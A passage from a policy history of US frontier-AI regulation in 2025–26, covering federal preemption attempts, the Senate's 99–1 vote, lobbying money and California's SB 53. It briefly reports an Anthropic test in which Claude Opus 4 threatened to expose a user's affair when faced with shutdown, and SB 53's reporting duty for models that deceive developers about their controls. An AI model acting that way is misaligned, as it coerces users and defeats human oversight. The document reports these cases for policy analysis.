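Newsom had signed 17 other generative AI bills in the previous month, on subjects such as deepfakes and watermarks. On the day of the veto, he asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to help the state develop "workable guardrails", and promised to work with the legislature on the subject in its next session. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and Astral Codex Ten noted that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's fiercest opponents, had invested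 in her company.

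## The push in 2025 to have Congress block state AI laws

Less than four months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, President Trump returned to office and revoked the Biden executive order that OpenAI had cited against the bill. The White House then asked companies and the public for suggestions for a new AI Action Plan. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes the administration's announcement, which promised to avoid "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on business. Vice President JD Vance had already told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The developers responded to the White House in March 2025. Congress had not passed a law on frontier models, so any binding rules in the near future were likely to come from the states.

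### OpenAI's offer

On 13 March 2025, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, Lehane, submitted the company's proposals, which put federal preemption first (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and proposed relieving developers of them through a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" with the federal government.

A developer would join the partnership "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". The Commerce Department would run it, perhaps through a redesigned US AI Safety Institute, and officials would learn about the developer's models and could test them on secure federal premises. In return, the developer would get classified intelligence about threats, protection for any information it shared, and an easier route to government contracts. It would also get "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that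 focus on frontier model security". OpenAI gave SB 1047 as its example of such a regulation.

If California had passed a new version of SB 1047 that required yearly audits, only developers outside the partnership would have needed an auditor. In a Bloomberg interview that Insurance Journal (2025) republished, Lehane said companies should volunteer partly because doing so would spare them "the state stuff", which he expected to be nowhere near as good as federal rules.

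This is very close to what critics had feared in 2023, that voluntary commitments would take the place of legislation. Campos had expected companies to cite their own policies as a reason not to legislate. OpenAI went further and proposed that taking part in a voluntary scheme should legally exempt a company from binding rules. OpenAI and six other companies had intended their 2023 White House commitments to last until regulation took over, but the 2025 proposal would have replaced regulation with a voluntary arrangement.

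Companies would also have had to do little in return for the exemption. Fortune (2025) pointed out that most of the top AI companies, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for government testing under Biden. The proposal contained no capability threshold, no duty to publish a safety framework and no condition under which a developer would have to hold back a model. OpenAI also did not explain what would happen to the exemption if a company failed a test or left the partnership. Elsewhere in the submission, it wrote that developers should follow common-sense technical standards and be "held accountable when they don't", but the partnership had no penalties.

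OpenAI's proposal would have exempted companies from state requirements if they voluntarily partnered with the federal government, without imposing federal requirements in their place. The European code of practice also rewards companies for signing voluntarily, but the AI Act binds them whether or not they sign.

The proposal was in some respects narrower than critics charged. It would have overridden only state rules on frontier model security, not every state AI law, and OpenAI did not claim that its Preparedness Framework made law unnecessary. The figure of 781 bills is therefore misleading, since most state AI bills dealt with matters such as deepfakes and discrimination. There is also a reasonable argument that relief from state law might have persuaded reluctant companies to submit to federal tests that were more informative than a state audit. The federal government knows things about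 biological and nuclear weapons that California does not, but it had no power to compel a developer to hand over a model.

OpenAI's other main argument was that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, and so could put American companies at a disadvantage. That is probably true, but it would be equally true of a federal law.

Fortune described OpenAI as no longer wanting federal legislation, although the company had called for it loudly a year or two earlier. OpenAI still needed some legislation, because it admitted in a footnote to its submission that overriding state laws "will require an act of Congress", but it no longer asked for an act that put duties on developers. In August 2024 Kwon had opposed SB 1047 because he said Congress should make the rules. Seven months later, OpenAI was asking Washington to remove the states' rules without proposing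 any to replace them.

### What Google, Meta and Anthropic asked for

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) called on the administration to support federal legislation that would override state laws affecting frontier models, without tying this to a voluntary scheme. Google considered regulating such models "properly a federal prerogative" and said a national framework should focus on national security, but did not specify what the framework would require of developers. It complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI, and suggested that technical standards might often work better than thresholds written into law.

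Google also wrote that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", a line that Platformer singled out. Google's safety framework is largely about misuse, such as a user's attempt to develop a biological threat. A company can consistently test for misuse and object to being held liable for it. But Google was rejecting the position Anthropic had taken in the SB 1047 debate, that a developer should share liability if its precautions were poor.

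Meta spent most of its submission on open models, arguing that export controls on them would give the market to Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. It also warned that fragmented state rules would raise costs and stifle innovation, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Platformer found that the word "safety" did not appear in the submission, which came about a month after Meta published its safety framework.

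Anthropic did not ask for preemption of state AI laws. Anthropic (2025) mainly recommended that the government get the staff, computers and classified facilities to test powerful models itself, and urged the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed worrying improvements in its ability to support some parts of biological weapons development. It said that if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers "should be required to test their systems for these risks".

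That was the only binding duty on developers' safety testing that any of the four companies suggested, and Anthropic made it conditional on officials first building the capacity to gather the evidence. On disclosure, Anthropic asked the administration only to "encourage" companies to share more about their testing and security. Amodei had been firmer with Newsom the previous August, when he welcomed a legal duty to publish safety plans. Platformer thought Anthropic was presenting its safety worries as national security concerns because the new administration would listen to nothing else, which would explain the softer wording.

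### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing certain state and local AI laws into President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The central clause, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, said "no state or political subdivision may enforce" a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the House added an exemption for laws with criminal penalties before passing the bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May.

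The moratorium was much broader than OpenAI's proposal. It covered decision systems used in hiring or lending as well as frontier models, and developers would not have had to do anything in return, such as share a model with the government or join a partnership. It also set no federal safety standard, so the most detailed rules left in the United States for frontier models would have been the ones developers had written for themselves and could change.

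Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) called the ban a top priority for Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, promoted it on social media, as did Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called it the "correct small government position". Fred Humphries, Microsoft's head of US government affairs, warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security".

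Most companies left the public argument to trade associations, such as the US Chamber of Commerce and the technology group INCOMPAS. This makes it harder to compare each developer's lobbying with its promises, because a member company can benefit from an association's campaign without signing anything. In public, supporters cited conflicting state rules and competition with China. None of the supporters Bloomberg Government quotes argued that the developers' safety frameworks made state laws unnecessary.

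### Anthropic's opposition and Amodei's alternative

Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against the provision, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). Anthropic declined to comment. Another source told Albergotti that White House officials had complained about the company at a meeting, and about its hiring of several former Biden officials. Most technology companies were trying to win the administration's favour at the time, so Anthropic was taking a commercial risk. Albergotti also suggested that its position might help it recruit AI researchers who preferred to work for a company they thought principled.

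On 5 June Amodei argued against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a New York Times article, summarised in *In 10 years, all bets are off* (Edwards, 2025). He was "sympathetic" to worries about inconsistent state laws and about China, but he called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" when AI might change the world fundamentally within two years. Without a federal plan, he wrote, it would leave the country with "no ability for states to act and no national policy as a backstop".

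Amodei proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Developers of the most capable models would have to publish how they tested for various risks and what steps they took before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did this voluntarily, but he wanted to write the practice into law because their incentives to stay transparent might change as models became more powerful. He illustrated what such tests could find with an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a user's affair when faced with being shut down.

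Amodei was using the voluntary frameworks as Hubinger and Christiano had hoped, as a model for a law and proof that companies could comply with it. But his standard would have required companies only to disclose their precautions, without requiring that those precautions be good. Ten months earlier, he had told Newsom that requiring publication alone would be too weak.

Amodei was also open to preemption. His federal standard could have superseded state laws, which would have addressed the complaint about a patchwork of state rules. He differed from OpenAI, Google and Meta mainly on timing. They wanted relief from state laws with no specific federal duty in place, while he wanted states to keep their powers until Congress had created one. If that federal law barred states from going further, California could not have added audit requirements, so even Anthropic's version carried some risk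 for people who wanted stricter rules.

*This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, offered a less generous explanation, arguing that established companies ask for regulation because it burdens their rivals and that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei got his way. The suspicion is reasonable, because a law that codifies what Anthropic already does would require almost nothing new of Anthropic. But it is a weak objection to this proposal. The rule would have applied only to companies working on the most capable models, so a small company that was not training such models would have had nothing to disclose. Anthropic's two largest rivals already published similar documents, and Meta and xAI had published frameworks too.

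### How the Senate came to vote 99–1

The House had attached the moratorium to a budget reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority but may contain only measures that affect the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore required states to stop enforcing their AI laws if they wanted certain federal broadband funds. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said that a version released on 25 June held $42 billion of broadband money "hostage". Cruz had made clear that states could still pass laws that applied to all technologies, such as general consumer protection laws.

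Several Republicans still objected. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's law against the unauthorised use of musicians' voices and likenesses, and Josh Hawley of Missouri promised to help strip the provision out. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin thought ten years "might be a little long". Republican leaders could lose only three of their senators' votes on the tax bill, so a few opponents had a lot of influence.

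Cruz and Blackburn then discussed a compromise that would shorten the freeze to five years. According to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025), it would bind only places that wanted a share of $500 million in additional broadband money. States could keep general laws that affected AI if those laws imposed no "undue or disproportionate burden", a phrase quoted in Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025). That condition could have caused years of litigation, because almost any law written with AI in mind puts a particular burden on AI.

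The deal collapsed during the final night of voting. Early on 1 July, Blackburn and Cantwell proposed removing the moratorium, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. Inside Privacy identifies Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, as the only senator to vote no. Communications Daily reported that Cruz voted to remove his own provision.

The vote count exaggerates how unpopular the idea was. Once the compromise had failed, its supporters had no reason to vote for a measure that was going to lose, and a senator who voted for removal might still have accepted a shorter freeze or a national standard. Cantwell herself said that the vote would let the Senate work on "a new federal framework". The vote does show that senators would not give up state laws without getting a federal rule in exchange.

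It is hard to credit Anthropic with the Senate's 99-1 vote against the moratorium. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, lists opposition from 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. They mostly objected over consumer protection, deepfakes and states' rights. A month before the vote, Albergotti had predicted that Anthropic's lobbying would probably make little difference because the provision already faced high hurdles. The committee's Democrats did quote Amodei's article in *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, and a warning from the head of an AI company was harder to dismiss as hostility to technology.

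### The defence bill and the executive order

The companies tried again within weeks. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported on 21 August that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI, after five states, including Texas and California, had passed significant laws. In a July 2025 post responding to the finished AI Action Plan, Anthropic had again asked for transparency standards for AI development.

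In November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so legislators can use it to pass measures that might fail on their own. The Center for American Progress dates the first reports to 17 November. The next day, President Trump wrote on social media that excessive state regulation was threatening the growth that AI investment had brought. Members of both parties objected again, and in early December the leaders left preemption out of the bill.

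Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard—not 50 discordant State ones". It said that a patchwork of 50 regimes was hard to comply with, especially for start-ups. It also said that some states were forcing developers to build "ideological bias" into their models, citing Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as an example, and that some state laws reached beyond the state's borders and interfered with interstate commerce.

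The order instructed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. States with such laws could lose some of their broadband money, an idea taken from the Senate's moratorium. Trump also told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state rules, except those on some subjects, including child safety.

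An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and OpenAI had already explained in a March footnote why Congress would have to act. Developers still had to obey state laws until Congress acted or a court struck them down. But the order put pressure on state legislators, who might hesitate to pass new laws if they expected a federal lawsuit or the loss of broadband money. It did not give companies legal certainty, and members of Congress returned to preemption in several bills in 2026.

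The grounds for the order have little to do with frontier safety. Colorado's law deals with unfair decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, which no developer's safety framework covers. Trump also did not justify the order by claiming that developers were already controlling catastrophic risks voluntarily. Like Newsom's veto, the order gave many developers a result they wanted, for reasons that did not depend on their voluntary commitments.

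### Company money and executives' money

US companies have to report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. OpenAI reported about $260,000 for 2023, $1.76 million for 2024 and roughly $3 million for 2025. Anthropic reported $280,000 for 2023, $720,000 for 2024 and slightly more than OpenAI for 2025. Meta reported more than $26 million for 2025, over four times as much as the other two combined.

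These totals cover every issue a company lobbies on, but leave out lobbying in the states. Meta's include privacy, competition and children's use of social media, so they are a poor measure of how hard it worked on frontier AI. Growing spending also does not necessarily mean growing opposition to regulation, since Anthropic's spending rose while it was lobbying against the moratorium and others were lobbying for it.

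The sums committed to elections are far larger. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). It began with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave together with his wife, Anna. The group wants a single national framework for AI instead of separate state laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's frontier AI safety bill.

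OpenAI says Brockman's donations are personal. In February 2026 it told staff that the company would not give money to super PACs itself, and that employees were free to support the causes they chose. The distinction matters when comparing OpenAI's lobbying with its commitments, because the company did not make the donations and they do not represent its policy. Still, Brockman helps to run OpenAI, and the super PAC's main aim is close to what OpenAI asked for in March 2025. A legislator deciding whether to support a bill that OpenAI dislikes could reasonably worry about both the company and the super PAC, even if nobody at OpenAI directs the super PAC's spending.

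After failing to get Congress to block state AI laws, Meta spent its own money on the elections of the people who write them. In the second half of 2025 it set up the American Technology Excellence Project, which supports candidates in state elections around the country, and a separate committee for California, to which it committed $20 million. By February 2026 Meta was preparing to spend about $65 million on state races.

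Anthropic also used company funds, but to support the other side. On 12 February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group led by two former members of Congress, one from each party. The group supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI, and it opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes strong protections. That matches the position Amodei took on the moratorium. The gift was more than six times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in 2025, but about a fifth of what Leading the Future had at its launch.

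## California's SB 53, which made published safety frameworks mandatory

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three experts for advice, and they published their final report in June 2025. They recommended that California "trust but verify" AI developers by requiring them to be more open about safety. Senator Wiener included many of their recommendations in his next bill, SB 53. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 on 12 September, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

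Legislators cited the companies' voluntary frameworks as a reason for the law. In the act's findings, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, they acknowledged that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice. But they found that not every developer reported enough to protect the public, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. A year earlier, the California Chamber of Commerce had cited the White House commitments when it urged the Assembly to reject SB 1047.

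### What the law requires

SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* used public estimates of computing power and found only three models above the computing threshold in May 2026, all made by OpenAI or xAI. Anthropic evidently considers itself covered. On 19 December 2025 it became the first major developer to publish a compliance plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

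A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the law's term for a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets its capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies, how it decides whether to release a model, how it uses outside testers, and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also cover models that the company uses only internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

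The framework must address catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

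When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can include this in the system card, the technical description that many developers already publish. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of risks from models they use internally.

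Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls also counts if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Senator Scott Wiener's office gives the example of a model that lies during routine testing about how well its controls are working, and calls this duty a world first.

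Developers may not punish employees who manage these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. Only the attorney general can sue a large developer for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

### What California dropped from SB 1047

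The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor".

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing power | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue |
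| Standard of safety | Reasonable care | Whatever the company's framework promises |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No rule beyond the framework |
| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to carry it out | No requirement |
| Third-party audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but the company discloses its use of outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
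| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the relevant risks |
| Cloud computing firms | Identity checks on large customers | No duties |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computing power, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $200 million in computing power to train, SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation would have been twenty times as large as SB 53's. But SB 1047 would have allowed fines only when a violation had done damage or created an imminent threat. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for failing to publish a framework or to follow it, even if nobody is in danger. In this respect SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 and closer to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024.

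SB 53's incident reporting rules are much weaker than those in SB 1047, which would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights. SB 53 requires them to report a theft only if it results in death or injury, by which point a warning would be of little use.

Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it left out smaller models. SB 53 has the same computing threshold and also exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. The state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to these definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them. Newsom may have minded a high threshold less in a disclosure law, but his signing of SB 53 suggests that he objected more to what SB 1047 required of developers than to which developers it covered.

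### How a published promise becomes a legal duty

Suppose a company's framework states that outside experts will spend 100 hours attacking a model's protections before release, but the company releases the model after 20 hours. In 2024, the company would have broken a promise, and a consumer-protection agency could have acted only by showing that the company had misled people. Under SB 53, the attorney general has to show only that the company did not follow its framework. The law also prohibits the company from making a materially false statement about having followed its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

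The company could still change the 100 hours to 20 before the release. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish and explain a material change, so the public might learn of the change only after the model was out. Anthropic had made a stricter promise in its 2023 policy, to publish changes before acting on them. A company that keeps such a clause in its framework is now legally required to follow it.

A company could also write from the start that it will consult outside experts "where appropriate". The attorney general would find it very hard to prove that the company had broken that promise. The framework has to address every subject on the law's list, but the Assembly committee's staff wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers to explain only "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. This gives companies a reason to be vague, because they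 can be fined for breaking a precise promise but probably not a loose one.

The fine may be too small to have much effect in either direction, since it is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company subject to it. A lawsuit accusing a developer of breaking its own safety rules would probably damage its reputation more than its finances.

SB 53 also lets developers decide whether to hold back a dangerous model. CSIS cites Anthropic's Mythos, which the company released in April 2026 to a limited set of vetted organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. The decision was consistent with what Anthropic had promised in Seoul, but CSIS points out that no authority could have forced the company to restrict the release.

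### OpenAI's request for a safe harbour

On 11 August 2025, while legislators were still negotiating the bill, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer sent Newsom a proposal that would have made most of the bill irrelevant to OpenAI. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant with its requirements if they either signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The obvious agency was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, which tests models by agreement with developers.

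Lehane did not name SB 53, but it was the main bill the request would have applied to. He also did not propose that developers would have to follow the code, or do well in the federal tests, to remain exempt. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the code and had already committed to working with CAISI, so under its own proposal it would have counted as complying with California's law before the legislature passed it.

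Most of its competitors also signed the code, so they would have qualified too. CSIS reports that xAI later made a testing agreement with CAISI, and Meta could have done the same.

Taken literally, the proposal would have prevented California from fining an exempt company for ignoring its framework or concealing an incident, and would have removed the company's duty to publish the framework. Under the EU's rules, as Wiener's office pointed out, companies disclose their safety plans privately to officials, whereas SB 53 requires them to publish a less detailed version.

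Developers that signed the code would still have had to obey the AI Act, so this half of Lehane's proposal had a binding law behind it. But the European Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, seven months after SB 53 took effect, and California cannot enforce European law. The other half, which relied on agreements with CAISI, had no safety statute behind it. A developer can decline to renew such an agreement, and Congress had not made the testing compulsory.

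Lehane's best argument was that federal and European bodies could do "safety reviews and testing that a state simply cannot do", because some tests require secret information. That is true, but SB 53 requires companies to publish their procedures and follow them, which a state can check, and does not require California to test anything. Lehane also warned against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to the California environmental law that has made housing much harder to build. SB 53 has no approval process that could delay a model in that way.

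His complaint about duplication was more reasonable, since a company that had written a framework for the EU should not have to write a completely different one for California. But SB 53 does not prevent a company from using the same framework for both, and it requires the company to incorporate international standards or explain how it approaches them.

nomadsvagabonds (2025), in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, drew a useful distinction between harmonisation and substitution. Governments harmonise their rules by agreeing on definitions and cutting repeated paperwork while each keeps its power to enforce. Substitution means that following one set of rules cancels the other. Lehane called his proposal harmonisation, but he was asking for substitution. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was now general counsel of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, was blunter. He accused OpenAI of trying to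 "gut" the bill, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

The final law contains a much narrower safe harbour. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal standard for incident reporting instead of California's, but only if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses this route and fails to meet the federal standard violates California law. A safe harbour can therefore remove duplicate work without ending state enforcement, but OpenAI had not asked for these conditions.

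In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) wrote that companies should "adhere to federal and global safety guidelines". In March it had asked the federal government to exempt companies from state rules in return for a voluntary partnership, and now it was asking California for much the same exchange. The letter is better evidence for critics of voluntary commitments than OpenAI's 2024 letter against SB 1047, because OpenAI now offered the commitments as a replacement for state law rather than as a supporting argument. As in 2024, however, OpenAI did not mention its Preparedness Framework, so it was using its agreements with governments, not its own scaling policy, to try to avoid a binding rule.

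### The subpoenas

That same month, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Calvin as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Encode, which had three full-time employees, received one too. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to tell the full story on X, because he did not want a fight with OpenAI to distract from the bill. His main complaint, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), was that OpenAI had demanded all his private communications about SB 53.

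OpenAI issued the subpoena in its legal battle with Elon Musk, who was challenging its planned corporate restructuring. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, quotes a newspaper report that the subpoena also asked for any communications between Encode, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin replied that no such documents existed and that Musk did not fund Encode. Encode refused to hand anything over, and by October it had heard nothing more.

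Calvin believed that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. OpenAI's Jason Kwon denied this. He said that subpoenas were a normal way to gather information in a lawsuit, and that Encode's support for Musk and its only partly disclosed funding raised "legitimate questions". He said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, similarly said in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* that the aim was to expose conflicts of interest.

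Encode's brief gave OpenAI a plausible reason to ask who funded the group. OpenAI's need for Calvin's messages about a state bill is much harder to explain, unless the company thought that Musk or another competitor was behind the bill, and it produced little evidence of that. Even Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

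Not all the subpoenas were about SB 53, though. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven groups had received them. Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, which also supported the bill. He said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of everyone his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. That looks more like a campaign about the lawsuit than about SB 53, although a small group can find it just as frightening.

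Calvin also objected to a LinkedIn post in which Lehane wrote that OpenAI had "worked to improve" SB 53. OpenAI may have suggested improvements in private, but its public request would have exempted it from the law.

### Who supported the bill and who opposed it

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, a few days before the final votes and without the hesitation it had shown over SB 1047. It argued that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already followed. It feared that without a law, competition would tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes and disclose less as their models became more powerful. It still preferred a federal law but expected AI to advance before one passed.

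This argument, like Amodei's letter to Newsom the year before, justifies legislation by the weakness of voluntary commitments. The bill also suited Anthropic, which already published most of what it required. The final text gave the company several things it had failed to get in 2024, including 15 days to report an incident and no identity checks for cloud customers. But in 2024 Anthropic had also wanted developers with poor safety plans to share liability for a catastrophe, and SB 53 creates no new liability for harm.

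The Assembly committee's register of positions lists OpenAI, Google and Meta as neither supporters nor opponents. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* reports that neither OpenAI nor Meta publicly opposed the bill, but Government Technology described the two companies as among the bill's "largest and most vocal opponents" and pointed to the technology industry's spending on super PACs. The register and the companies' public statements fit IAPP's account better, though OpenAI's letter shows that a company could try to escape the bill's requirements without formally opposing it.

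After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, and OpenAI welcomed "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI was probably referring to the provision on federal incident-reporting standards. In 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law.

The trade associations did oppose the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked for amendments in a joint letter, which the Assembly committee reproduced. They objected that the bill let small companies with dangerous models escape its requirements, and cited China's DeepSeek. Lehane, by contrast, had urged Newsom to exempt smaller developers. The associations also thought a $1 million fine for a paperwork error was excessive, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation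 before being penalized. In a letter included in the Senate analysis, Chamber of Progress called the safety requirements impractical and feared that publication would help competitors and criminals.

Neither letter, as the legislature's staff reproduced it, contains the argument that voluntary commitments made the law unnecessary. By 2025 the bill's supporters were the ones citing those commitments. The Secure AI Project, another sponsor, told legislators that the requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", and Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". That description was more accurate than Wiener's similar claim about SB 1047, because SB 53 let each company decide the content of its framework.

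### Was the law too weak to matter?

The argument that SB 53 asks for little more than companies already do helped it pass, but it is also a reason to think the law may not change much. According to the Assembly committee's staff, Wiener removed stronger provisions from earlier drafts to satisfy opponents, including independent audits from 2030, a maximum fine of $10 million, public disclosure of risks from internal use, and the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. Newsom's own experts had stressed the value of independent evaluation. KQED criticized the law in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

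Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argued that late amendments had left too few people protected. The amendments removed protection for contractors, who include many of the outside experts who attack models to find weaknesses. Among employees, only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents gained the new rights.

SB 53 indirectly helps employees outside the safety team. California already protected workers who reported violations of the law, and a large developer that ignores its framework now violates SB 53. An engineer on another team could report that the company skipped tests its framework required and be protected under the older law. They would have less protection when reporting a danger that the framework did not mention.

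In a December 2026 post on X, which 凤凰网科技 translated, Amodei defended SB 53 against the claim that Anthropic had backed a diluted law. He said Anthropic had earlier written a stronger draft, which the bill's drafters used as one of their sources. According to him, they then had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would support the bill or stay neutral. He said Anthropic had made clear that SB 53 was only a start, and that its passage had since allowed the company to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

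His account of the politics is plausible, because the large companies had all fought SB 1047, which failed. But he did not name the company that had to be won over, and outsiders cannot compare the earlier draft with the law. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it also called for developers to give more detail about their tests and for regulators to be able to update the rules. It did not ask for the audits that Wiener had just removed.

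CSIS compared six state bills with the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic, tracking them to June 2026. It found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. No newer bill it examined in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan included SB 1047's shutdown requirement. CSIS suggests that SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect", because the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards the same text after it passed. The Massachusetts example seems to conflict with Amodei's claim that SB 53 opened the way to stronger laws there, although he may have had a different bill in mind.

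The pattern fits the experiments in which modest voluntary programmes reduced support for much stricter rules, but it does not prove that the frameworks were the cause. Company lobbying and the threat of a veto could have produced the same result even if no developer had published a framework. Illinois also broke the pattern by approving SB 315, a bill that kept mandatory third-party evaluation, before CSIS finished its comparison.

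## New York, Illinois and OpenAI's change of position in 2026

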